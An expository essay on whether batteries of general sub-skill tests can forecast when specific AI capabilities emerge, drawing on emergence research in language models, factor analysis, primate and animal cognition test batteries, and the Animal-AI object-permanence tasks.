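# Can Batteries of Generic Sub-Skill Tests Predict When Specific AI Capabilities Emerge?

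## The question and the two views behind it

Capability forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do a particular task. Most people who do this are evaluators, who work at AI companies, government institutes and universities and test what systems can do. Ordinary testing measures systems that already exist, so it is of limited use to a company about to train a larger model, or to a government that needs a year to prepare for a capability no system has yet.

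One proposal comes from psychology. An employer can use tests of reasoning, memory and verbal skill to predict how a recruit will manage in an unfamiliar job, and researchers who compare chimpanzees, children and other animals also use sets of general tests. An AI evaluator could likewise test general sub-skills in today's systems and use the results to forecast a specific capability. This is attractive because evaluators can measure the sub-skills before the capability itself appears. The proposal works only if specific capabilities are combinations of more general ones, and researchers disagree about whether they are.

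### Capabilities, sub-skills and emergence

A *capability* is what a system can do under suitable conditions. A test score is evidence about a capability, and sometimes poor evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes how scores can misrepresent capabilities. Test questions leak into training data, so a model can recite the answers. Human annotators label wrong answers as right, and changing a name in an arithmetic problem can shift a model's score drastically. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. One way to check this is to compare scores across many models. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate, and more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. If the correlation with the geography quiz is just as strong, the scores give no grounds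 for treating mathematical ability as distinct.

The *target capability* is the one whose arrival the evaluator wants to predict. A *sub-skill* is a more general ability that many target capabilities probably need. A *battery* is a set of different tests that evaluators give to the same systems to compare the results. A system's *ability profile* is the list of ability levels estimated from its results.

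Researchers have not settled which sub-skills to test. Hernández-Orallo, in a chapter for the OECD, proposes 14 abilities. The ADeLe Team, a research group that rates how much of each ability a task demands, uses 18. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the hierarchy of broad and narrow abilities behind nearly all the major individual intelligence tests for humans. The ADeLe Team thinks the initial choice matters less than it seems, as long as someone then checks which abilities predict a model's results. That is a fair answer for capabilities that some models already have, but there is nothing yet to check against for a capability that no model has.

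A capability *emerges* when it appears in larger, later or longer-trained systems after being absent, or near chance, in earlier ones. This usage goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the paper's plots, performance stays near chance up to some critical scale, then rises well above chance. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of short sums and multiplications, but scores jumped at 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

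Extrapolating from a curve like that doesn't help, because the flat part doesn't show where the curve will bend. Even a model's developers can misread one. GPT-3's largest version did no better than chance on a test of word meanings when given only one worked example, and its developers wondered whether the architecture or the training objective was at fault. Wei and colleagues recount that Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test at 540 billion parameters, without the change of architecture that GPT-3's developers had suggested. Getting advance warning therefore requires measuring something other than the target score, and sub-skills are the obvious candidate.

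In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. If a model improves steadily on each part of an answer but earns credit only when the whole answer is correct, its score stays near zero for a long time and then jumps. Under a rule that gives partial credit, the score rises gradually.

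The objection is still disputed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that the sudden turn remained on two multiple-choice exams even with graded scores. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that partial credit can mislead too. A model that answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. The dispute probably matters less for forecasting than its intensity suggests. Many capabilities that evaluators care about count only when the whole task is done correctly, so the jump in the all-or-nothing score is the event to predict. If some smooth quantity underlies that jump, it would make forecasting easier.

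### Two views of how capabilities arise

According to the *shared-component view*, many capabilities draw on a small common set of sub-skills. According to the *branching view*, systems acquire capabilities separately, so systems with equal sub-skill scores can go on to acquire different capabilities. Suppose two systems get the same score on every test in a battery, and neither can yet do the target task. If the shared-component view is right, they are about equally close to doing it and should get there at about the same point in similar further training. If the branching view is right, one may acquire the capability soon and the other never, and we couldn't tell from their scores which one will.

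The ADeLe Team states the shared-component premise that all cognitive tasks have common ground, which a moderate number of abilities may capture. Some of the better evidence for something like this comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks that chain the simple ones together, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then putting it in capitals. They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using copies saved at intervals during training, and recorded when accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold.

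Tasks emerged in much the same order across models, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, where 1 would mean an identical order. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved naming a word's first letter, perhaps because the test for that skill missed an ability the models could already use inside a longer task.

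From a stable order, an evaluator can conclude that components usually come before composites, but cannot predict how long the composite will then take or whether it will come at all. The agreement between models also dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues set the threshold relative to each model's own best score.

The most informative experiments for the branching view repeat the same training run with a different random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting values. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with half a billion parameters, randomized its final layers in 80 different ways, and trained every copy on the same mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the copies split into two groups. One scored near zero because it never learned to answer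 in the required format. The other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Part of the difference therefore reflects only format, but the split also appeared in a continuous measure, so the scoring rule did not create it. A model three times the size learned the format under every seed.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar result over the course of training. They used ten seeds at each of five model sizes on the task of continuing a repeated sequence. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned the task. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten learned it, but at widely different training steps.

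The diverging runs had the same size and the same data, so these results show that size and data do not determine the outcome. They do not refute the battery idea, because nobody had first matched the runs on a battery of sub-skills, and sub-skill scores might have told them apart. There is some reason to think that a fine enough measurement could. In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues examined, the capability arrived together with particular attention patterns (consistent tendencies to draw on certain earlier words when predicting the next one). When they copied those patterns into the last saved version from before the jump, most of the missing performance appeared. The successful models had therefore changed internally in a way an investigator could detect, though this does not show that anyone could detect such a change early enough to predict the capability. A sub-skill or internal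 change that should appear before the target capability is a *precursor*.

The branching view also allows a weaker kind of forecast. Zhao and colleagues found that the chance of a successful run mostly rose gradually with model size, even where performance in single runs seemed to jump. An evaluator could then predict what share of runs will succeed, though this would be little help to a company that can afford only one run.

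### Four kinds of prediction

The phrase "predicting AI capabilities" covers at least four tasks, and success at one is easy to mistake for success at another.

One task is to predict whether an existing model will succeed on a new item, meaning a question or problem it has not yet been given. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a method for doing this from a model's ability profile.

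Another task is to predict an existing model's score on a whole benchmark (a standard set of questions with known answers) without having seen the model's result on it. Kearns did this with 4,395 public models and 19 sub-tests of a single benchmark, using a statistical model fitted to some of the sub-tests to predict scores on one left out.

In both of these tasks the model already exists, and anyone with access could run the test. Predicting the result saves effort, and a good prediction is evidence that the profile is informative. But the model already either has the capability or lacks it, so neither task involves predicting when a capability will emerge.

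Predicting the score of a stronger future model is a different task. Kearns summarises a method by Ruan and colleagues, who fit curves to the scores of weaker models and extend them to stronger ones. Multiple-choice scores are especially hard to extend this way. Such a forecast bears indirectly on "when". It can be used to estimate how strong a model must be to reach a given score, but predicting a date also requires a forecast of when somebody will train a model that strong.

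Finally, one can try to predict the time or training step at which a capability appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) gives an example from Pythia, a family of small public models. At one checkpoint, an early internal pattern had already reached about ten times its baseline, while the model still had almost no ability to copy a repeated sequence. By the next checkpoint, that ability had risen sharply.

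Only forecasts about stronger models and about timing bear directly on the evaluator's question, and different kinds of forecast need different measures of quality. A *back-test* checks a method against existing results that the forecaster did not use to fit it. Warnings should also be judged by their *lead time*, which is how long before the event they come, and by the number of *misses* (events without a prior warning) and *false alarms* (warnings without an event). A method can perform very well in a back-test on new questions and still have a lead time of zero.

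Work by Liu and colleagues shows how easily the kinds can be confused. They reconstructed the learning curves of composite tasks they had withheld, accounting for roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in most models. At each training step, however, the method uses the scores of other tasks at that same step. It also needs an internal representation of the withheld task, which comes from prompts the model already answers correctly. The method therefore fills in a missing curve, and would give no advance notice of a capability that no model has. When the researchers allowed only simple tasks as inputs, the average error grew for every model, by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1, so composite tasks evidently share something that their components do not show.

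### When every sub-skill is necessary

How sub-skills combine matters as much as whether systems share them. Suppose three-digit addition needs five sub-skills: reading the numbers, adding single digits, carrying, keeping the columns straight and writing the answer in the required form. These combine *conjunctively*, meaning that a failure in any one makes the answer wrong. If each sub-skill succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of a correct sum is *p* to the fifth power.

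Under *compensatory* combination, strength in one sub-skill makes up for weakness in another. The simplest version averages the scores. The table compares the two.

| Level of the five sub-skills | Success if all five are necessary | Success if they average out |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| All at 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| All at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Four at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.74 |

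In the conjunctive column, the step from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points, while the step from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. Steady growth in the sub-skills therefore produces a late, steep rise in the capability that requires them all. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection uses the same formula, but with the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model produces one at a time) in place of the number of sub-skills.

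Berti and colleagues cite similar real figures for three-digit addition, with accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The fifth roots of these accuracies are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.96, which show no obvious jump. Gradual improvement in sub-skills can therefore produce a sharp rise in overall accuracy, though the calculation doesn't show that addition has five parts, since fourth or sixth roots would also give a more gradual series. It also assumes that the sub-skills are independent. If they tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, the true success rate is higher than *p* to the fifth, and if they always do, it is just *p*.

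So far this supports using the battery, because an evaluator who measures all five sub-skills and knows that they combine by multiplication can predict the steep rise while the target score is still near the floor.

The last row of the table shows how a forecast can fail when the battery omits a sub-skill. Suppose the battery covers four of the five sub-skills, all four score 0.9, and the evaluator assumes that the unmeasured one is about as good. The evaluator forecasts a success rate of 0.59, but the unmeasured sub-skill is at 0.1 and the true rate is 0.07. If that sub-skill then improves to 0.9, success rises from 0.07 to 0.59 while every score in the battery stays the same, and the evaluator misses the change. Under compensatory combination, the same omission causes a much smaller error, because the evaluator expects 0.90 and gets 0.74.

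A single overall battery score adds to the problem because it hides uneven sub-skills. Five sub-skills all at 0.74 have the same average as four at 0.9 and one at 0.1, but multiplying the scores gives 0.22 for the first set and 0.07 for the second. Something like strict conjunction does occur in language models. Baherwani and colleagues found that the model needs two attention patterns together for the sequence-repetition task, one that looks at the previous word and one that copies.

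The arithmetic also makes it harder to decide between the two views. If two systems match on every test and then diverge, they may acquire capabilities separately, as the branching view holds. Or capabilities may share components, and the battery left one out. Both explanations fit the same results. Researchers could support the second by finding the missing sub-skill and showing that it predicts the difference in a fresh set of systems. Without that step, a defender of the shared-component view could explain away any failed prediction by pointing to some sub-skill nobody has measured.

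### What correlated scores can show

Most work on shared components starts from correlations. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ask the usual question of whether benchmark scores reflect many independent abilities or a few shared factors.

Suppose a few hundred models take three tests, in reading, logic and arithmetic. Models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. The correlation between reading and logic is 0.72, between reading and arithmetic 0.63, and between logic and arithmetic 0.56.

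*Factor analysis* explains such a pattern by an unseen variable, the factor. Each test score is the factor multiplied by a weight, called a loading, plus an error specific to that test. If the scores are standardized, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for reading, 0.8 for logic and 0.7 for arithmetic reproduce all three correlations exactly. A factor that accounts for much of the variation across a whole battery is called a *general factor*.

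The perfect fit here is not evidence for a single factor. With three tests, the model has three free loadings to fit three correlations, so one factor will fit almost any three tests that correlate positively. Four tests give six correlations but only four loadings, so a single-factor model can fail to fit. This is one reason a battery needs a good number of tests.

*Principal component analysis* looks similar but does something simpler. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. For the three tests, the best weights are nearly equal (0.60, 0.58 and 0.55), and the resulting component captures 76% of the variation, while the factor accounts for only 65%. Kearns explains that the method has no separate term for error, so the component includes the quirks of individual tests. A component is a useful summary of the scores, but treating it as an ability requires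 further argument.

*Item response theory* analyzes single questions instead of whole tests. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*, a sharpness *a* and a guessing rate *c*. The chance of a right answer is then *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))). For a logic question with four options, *c* is 0.25. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right 62.5% of the time. A model two units above the difficulty gets it right 91% of the time, and a model two units below 34% of the time, which is not far from guessing. Putting models and questions on one scale is convenient for extrapolation, but the ADeLe Team objects that the scale depends on which models and benchmarks went into it, and those change every few months.

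None of the three methods shows that the correlations have a shared cause. Larger models might read, reason and calculate better for three unconnected reasons. Their test scores could then correlate with the logarithm of model size at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the same values as the earlier loadings. If size were all that linked the tests, their correlations with one another would again be 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The analysis would return the same general factor, even though reading skill contributed nothing to arithmetic. Kearns argues that something close to this happens in practice, and that the dominant factor in language-model scores is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. An evaluator who forecasts from such a factor learns only that larger models do better, which was already known, and cannot use it to distinguish between two models of the same size.

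Factor analysis has a further limitation for forecasting because it relies on differences between systems. As the ADeLe Team points out, if most models of a generation lack an ability, or most have it, the ability produces hardly any differences among them and the analysis cannot extract it. A sub-skill that every current model lacks may be the one holding the target capability back, and correlating current scores cannot reveal it.

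## Test batteries for chimpanzees, children and other animals

Psychologists who compare species also disagree about whether abilities are shared or separate. Humans have symbolic mathematics and science, and other primates do not. One explanation is that a larger brain improves every mental operation, from memory and learning to planning. Another is that each species evolved particular skills for the problems it faced, just as birds that hide food evolved exceptional memories. If the first explanation is right, humans should outscore apes by a similar margin on every kind of test. If the second is right, the margin should be wide on some kinds of test and narrow or absent on others.

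### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

Herrmann, Call and colleagues built a battery to decide between these explanations in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave it to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. None had seen the tasks before. The children had been talking for about a year but were years from starting school. Each participant completed the whole battery, which took three to five hours over several days.

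Ten of the 16 tasks concern the physical world. Four are about space, such as keeping track of a reward after it changes location. Two are about quantities, such as picking the larger of two amounts. Four are about causality, such as working out from a noise where a reward is. The six social tasks cover learning from a demonstration, communication, and *theory of mind*, the ability to understand what others see, know or want. In one theory-of-mind task, the participant watches someone try and fail to do something, and must work out what that person intended. The table gives the average proportion of correct responses on each of these six scales.

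| Scale (number of tasks) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space (4) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Quantities (2) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Causality (4) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Social learning (1) | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Communication (3) | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Theory of mind (2) | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Overall, the children and the chimpanzees both scored 68% on the physical tasks, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved specialized social skills, since a general advantage would have shown up in both domains.

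The children's social advantage is the better-supported half of this result, since they beat both ape species on five of the six social tasks, but its size is less certain. The published social score matches the average of the three social scales, so social learning makes up a third of the score even though it is a single task with three trials. Without that task, the gap between children and chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20.

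The tie on physical tasks is less certain. Children did better than chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks. Chimpanzees did far better on the fourth, using a stick to get an out-of-reach reward (74% against 23%), but that task had only one trial. Without it, the children averaged 80% on causality and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem and allow that the distinctively human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's mental states.

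The quantity scale is the most interesting for predicting abilities. The children scored 67% and the chimpanzees 68%, yet the children will go on to learn written arithmetic, which no other primate has developed. Nearly equal scores came before very different abilities, as we would expect on the branching view. Herrmann and colleagues argue instead that social skills let children absorb their culture's knowledge, including its mathematics. If so, the battery already tested the component that matters for arithmetic, under social learning and communication. This is plausible, but the study did not follow the children to see whether those with the best social scores learned arithmetic sooner.

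### How individuals differ within a species

To find out whether a chimpanzee uses the same ability for two different tasks, researchers check whether the individuals who do well on one task also do well on the other. They can't learn this by comparing species averages. *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities*, published by Herrmann's group in 2010, applied factor analysis to the scores of the 106 chimpanzees and 105 children on 15 tasks.

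The children's scores showed three factors, one each for spatial, physical and social cognition. The chimpanzees' scores showed a similar spatial factor and only one other, which combined physical and social tasks. No general factor emerged. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) note in *A Modular Mind?* that a single factor could not account for the chimpanzees' scores, and that the mixed factor covered just two physical and two social tasks.

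Even these two factors were weak. In *The Structure of Ape (Hominoidea) Intelligence*, Kaufman, Reynolds and Kaufman (2019) reanalysed the data and pointed out that five of the seven loadings in the chimpanzee model were no higher than about 0.17. Squaring a loading gives the share of a task's variation that the factor accounts for, so the factors accounted for about 3% or less of the variation in most of the tasks.

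Hopkins and colleagues, in *Chimpanzee intelligence is heritable* (2014), gave 13 of the tasks to a second sample of 99 captive chimpanzees and got a different result. In a principal component analysis, the spatial tasks, the tool and causality tasks, and the social tasks loaded on three separate components. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues, in *Comparative psychometrics* (2018), suspect that the method and the choice of tasks caused the difference. For example, Hopkins and colleagues left out a task on adding quantities that had belonged to the mixed factor in the earlier study.

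Part of the problem is that the scores are not very repeatable. Hopkins's group retested 86 of their chimpanzees an average of 2.4 years later. Kaufman and colleagues found that the correlations between the first and second scores on each task ran from −0.09 to 0.48, with a median of 0.24. The corresponding correlations for two-and-a-half-year-old children on a standard intelligence test run from 0.72 to 0.84, though those children took the test again after only three weeks.

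Low repeatability limits how strongly tasks can correlate with each other. The expected correlation between two tasks is at most the square root of the product of their repeatabilities. If both have a repeatability of 0.24, the limit is 0.24, even if they depend on exactly the same ability. Weak correlations between ape tasks are therefore poor evidence that the abilities are separate. The limit may be somewhat higher, because some of the chimpanzees will have changed in the two years between tests, and the retest would then understate how reliable their scores were on a single occasion.

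Kaufman and colleagues also compared 11 models of the first set of scores. A model with a single general factor fitted poorly. Models that combined a general factor with narrower ones, such as spatial processing and communication, fitted well, but some of the narrower factors did not reappear when the same animals took the tests again. Most of the models produced no solution when applied to data from Herrmann's 106 chimpanzees.

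### The dispute over general intelligence in animals

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and one factor accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores. Amici and colleagues cite studies of mice in which the figure is 23 to 44%. In their review *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik judged recent results in rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but wanted further tests of that interpretation.

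Hopkins and colleagues provide one of the better arguments for general intelligence in chimpanzees. The first component of their chimpanzees' scores accounted for 23.6% of the variation, and they estimated its heritability at 0.54, meaning that genetic differences explain about half of the variation between chimpanzees on that component. Pure measurement error would not run in families, so the component reflects a real difference between the animals. That difference may not be intelligence, however, because inherited boldness or interest in food could also raise scores across the battery.

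The figures are also smaller than they sound. The Language Log post *When half of a quarter is all, or at least mostly*, about newspaper reports that genes govern chimpanzee intelligence, points out that the finding amounts to half of a quarter of the variation in test results. If every pair of 13 tasks correlated at only 0.17, the first component would still explain 23.6% of the variance.

In comparisons across species, a single factor accounts for much more of the variation. Amici and colleagues report that it accounted for about 85% in Deaner and colleagues' analysis of 24 primate genera and over 65% in Reader and colleagues' analysis of 62 species. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, also argue that species differ mainly on a general factor. They add that in humans general intelligence helps with problems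 that some theorists assign to specialized mechanisms, such as detecting cheats. The 85% and the 40% are not comparable, because averaging over a whole species or genus removes most of the error in individual scores and makes any common factor look bigger.

Amici and colleagues tested the general account using individual scores from 99 animals on 17 tasks. The animals belonged to four species of great ape and three species of monkey. The tasks covered four domains: inhibition, memory, tracking a reward when cups switch places, and understanding which cloth or string to pull to get food. The statistical model separated a species' overall performance from how much better or worse it did in a particular domain. Each accounted for 17% of the variation, and error accounted for the remaining 66%.

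The domain effect arose because species ranked differently in different domains, so no single ranking could describe them all. Spider monkeys did best at choosing the right cloth or string, and orangutans did best at inhibition. These differences don't rule out a general factor, and in this analysis the general and domain effects were equally large.

The design leaves some doubt about the domain effect, because different people tested different species and four of the six experimenters worked in only one domain. When Amici and colleagues analysed only the three monkey species, all tested by the same person, the domain effect was 13%, so the experimenters probably did not create it. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) provides further evidence against a simple ranking, because its 18 macaques and baboons got results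 largely comparable to those of apes on Herrmann's battery.

Other critics accept the correlations but dispute what they mean. Burkart and colleagues' review drew 28 published commentaries. One, by Arden and Zietsch (2017), is titled *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. In another, Scott-Phillips and Barton call general intelligence a statistical abstraction and argue that we can infer nothing from it about how minds work or evolved. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, raises the possibility that every task depends on associative learning, such as learning that a certain colour goes with food. Differences in this ability could then make all the scores correlate.

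How much this matters depends on what the battery is for. Explaining the evolution of intelligence requires knowing whether the common factor is reasoning, associative learning or appetite. Any of the three could be used to predict performance on a new task, but only if the new task also depends on it, so a factor that is really appetite will not predict performance on a task without food.

In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) analysed the correlations between pairs of tasks instead of extracting factors. They argue that methods which reduce many scores to a few can give spurious results when researchers misapply them. The correlations were reliably positive in all four mammal species and five of the seven bird species, but low on average. Principal component analysis always returns a first component, and weak positive correlations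 are enough to give every task a positive weight on that component.

Some results give more support to a general factor. Banerjee and colleagues found one in 22 cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, and *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports one in pigeons. In *Are there geniuses among the apes?*, Herrmann and Call found some apes that did consistently well, and clusters of abilities such as inference and learning, but no general factor. The evidence on apes fits a weak general factor alongside several narrower ones better than it fits either extreme. But nobody has yet found a set of narrower factors that holds across groups of chimpanzees.

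### What a battery needs to show

Völter and colleagues think the debate about general intelligence has distracted researchers from the more basic problem of not knowing what their tasks measure. They propose three steps.

First, researchers should check that animals that fail a test make the kind of mistake expected from lacking the ability it is meant to measure. In the *A-not-B task*, for example, an animal finds food under cup A several times, then watches the experimenter put food under cup B. Choosing A again suggests that the animal could not hold back a habit, but it may not have been paying attention. Adding a third cup that never holds food helps to distinguish these explanations. An animal that fails through habit will choose A, while a distracted one will sometimes choose the third cup.

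The second step is to test the same animals again and keep only the tasks that rank them consistently. Much of the Primate Cognition Test Battery does badly by this standard.

The third step is a *multi-trait multi-method battery*, which measures each of several abilities with several different tasks. Suppose researchers test inhibition and memory, each once with cups and once on a touchscreen. The table shows two invented sets of correlations they might get.

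| Pair of tests | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability, different equipment | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Different abilities, same equipment | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Different abilities, different equipment | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If inhibition and memory are real and distinct abilities, tests of the same ability should agree with each other more than with tests of anything else. Alternatively, the scores may mostly reflect how well an animal copes with cups or touchscreens. A battery with only one task per ability can't distinguish these possibilities, and Herrmann's battery has only one task for social learning.

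Tests that share a label may not measure the same ability. One example is *inhibitory control*, the ability to hold back a strong but wrong response. Researchers measure it with the A-not-B task, with tasks in which the animal must reach around a transparent barrier to get food, and with *delay of gratification* tasks, in which it gives up a small reward now for a larger one later. Völter and colleagues used individual results from three of the monkey species that Amici's group had studied to check whether animals that did well on one such task also did well on others.

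Five of the nine correlations between delay of gratification and other inhibition tasks were negative. Spider monkeys that waited longer did significantly worse on a task that required them not to pick the nearest cup. Among the remaining inhibition tasks, eight of nine correlations were positive, but only two of those were statistically significant. Each comparison included only 5 to 19 animals, and Völter and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a moderate correlation would take 84. The results can't show that inhibitory control is several abilities, but they give little reason to treat it as a single ability.

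Small samples are not the whole explanation, because the same problem appears in a meta-analysis of self-control in more than 33,000 people, cited by Völter and colleagues. The average correlation was only 0.15 among laboratory tasks that require attention and restraint, 0.21 among delay tasks, and 0.11 between the two groups, the last of which was not statistically significant. *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs* reports a principal component analysis that put delay of gratification on one component, with short-term memory and the ability to relearn a reversed rule, and the A-not-B task on another. A researcher who used only one of these tasks could draw quite different conclusions about an animal's inhibitory control depending on the task.

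More testing per animal helps with the second step. Bohn and colleagues, in *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026), gave six tasks to 48 great apes of four species in ten sessions over a year and a half. Stable characteristics of the individual predicted performance better than species or other group differences. Amici and colleagues had found almost the reverse, with individual differences accounting for less than 4% of the variation. But they gave each animal only one or two trials on several tasks, so real differences between individuals would have been hard to tell from error. Although the scores in Bohn's study were repeatable, the apes' scores on different social tasks did not correlate, according to Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence*.

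### Variation between species and variation between individuals

Some of the disagreement about general intelligence comes from mixing up two questions that can have completely different answers. One is whether species that do well on one task also do well on others. The other is whether the same is true of individuals within a species. Some researchers write *G* for a general factor across species and *g* for one within a species.

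In a hypothetical test, four animals from each of three species do two tasks scored out of 10. The species averages are 2, 5 and 8 on both tasks. Within each species, every animal scores one point above or below average on each task, with one animal for each of the four possible combinations. The two tasks correlate at 0.86 across the 12 animals, and the species averages correlate perfectly. Within any one species the correlation is zero, so once we know an animal's species, its score on the first task doesn't help us predict its score on the second.

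Test scores can correlate across species for several reasons. One species may be more motivated by food than another, or see the apparatus better, and so do better on every test. Two independent abilities may also have evolved together because both were useful for the same way of life, as Amici and colleagues suggest for living in groups. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee and colleagues studied variation within a species because they considered it unclear whether the correlations across primate species came from shared mechanisms or from spurious associations.

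The largest comparison of inhibitory control, by MacLean and colleagues, had a full sample of 567 animals from 36 species. It used the A-not-B task and a *cylinder task*, in which the animal must reach in through the open end of a transparent tube instead of bumping into its side. Species that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, which seemed to support the idea that both tasks measure a single ability.

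Völter and colleagues then looked at the 192 animals that had done both tasks, from the 15 species with enough animals to analyse. After controlling for species, success on the A-not-B task did not predict success on the cylinder task. Animals that passed the A-not-B task did about 18% worse on the cylinder task, but that difference could be due to chance. The A-not-B task had only one trial, so the researchers could have missed a weak positive relationship, but their analysis had an 81% chance of detecting a 35% advantage and found none.

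Differences within a species may not have the same structure as differences between species. In Herrmann's data, the division into physical and social tasks describes the difference between children and chimpanzees fairly well, but not the differences among the chimpanzees, whose second factor mixed the two kinds of task. Social learning produced the widest gap of any task between children and chimpanzees, yet it could reveal little about how one chimpanzee differs from another. The chimpanzees averaged only 10% on it, so most of them must have failed most of the trials.

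## Separating object permanence from other skills in artificial agents

Factor analysis needs scores from many individuals, but an AI evaluator may have only one system to assess. Suppose an artificial agent watches a reward disappear behind one of three walls, which are reachable only by ramps, and then fails to find the reward. The agent may lack *object permanence*, the understanding that objects still exist when they are out of sight. Or it may have forgotten which wall to go to, or be bad at climbing ramps. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to explain how little we can learn from a single failure.

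Success is also ambiguous, because an agent that has often found rewards by going forward and turning left will find one behind the left-hand wall without keeping track of it.

Psychologists have also had trouble separating object permanence from other skills in babies. Jean Piaget noticed that infants under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they lack object permanence. Many later researchers disagree, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. A younger baby may know the toy is there but forget to search, or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to get it.

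### Animal-AI and O-PIAAGETS

*Animal-AI* is a simulated three-dimensional arena in which researchers can recreate experiments from animal psychology. Green and yellow balls are rewards, and red patches, called lava, end the trial. Designers can add walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. Its first major use was the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which contestants knew which objects might appear but not what the tests would be. According to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), publishing the tests first would have prevented the organisers from seeing how agents performed with no prior knowledge of them. The organisers have since released all 900 tasks, in ten levels, one of which covers object permanence and working memory.

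*O-PIAAGETS* is a much larger battery of object-permanence tasks in the same arena. Burden and colleagues used 2,188 of its tasks, most of them based on three designs. In the cup task, taken from the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a reward drops behind one of three walls and the agent must choose a ramp, and it cannot go back if it chooses wrongly. In the grid task, the reward falls into one of up to 12 holes in the floor. In the chick task, taken from experiments on day-old chicks, a reward rolls away, the lights go out, and when they come back on the reward is behind a wall.

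Each design also has control versions that keep the reward in view, for example with transparent walls or shallow holes. An agent that fails these controls has some problem other than a lack of object permanence.

### From passes and failures to an ability profile

The first of three steps in Burden and colleagues' method was to label every task with its demands. For 69 of the simpler Olympics tasks, these were the reward's distance and size, whether it started behind the agent, and whether it was to the left or right.

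They then wrote a *measurement layout*, a set of equations that calculate an agent's chance of success from these demands and the agent's abilities and biases. The building block is σ(ability − demand), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), so ability has the same units as demand. An agent with a navigation ability of 3 reaches a reward 3 units away half the time, one 2 units away 73% of the time, and one 4 units away 27% of the time. This resembles item response theory, but the difficulty comes from the task itself rather than from other systems' results, so one agent's results are enough.

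The layout for the Olympics tasks has three equations:

- navigation = σ(*n* − *d*(1 + *b*/2) + *rx*)
- vision = σ(*v* − *s*)
- success = (1 − *e*) × navigation × vision + *e* × *k*

The agent has navigation ability *n*, visual ability *v*, and a tendency *r* to veer right. The reward is at distance *d*, and *b* runs from 0 if it is in front of the agent to 1 if it is behind, so a reward 2 units behind counts as 3 units away. The reward's side is *x* (−1 for left, 1 for right), and *s* is higher for smaller rewards. The noise level *e* sets how much of a fixed success rate *k* is mixed in, to allow for results that the abilities don't explain.

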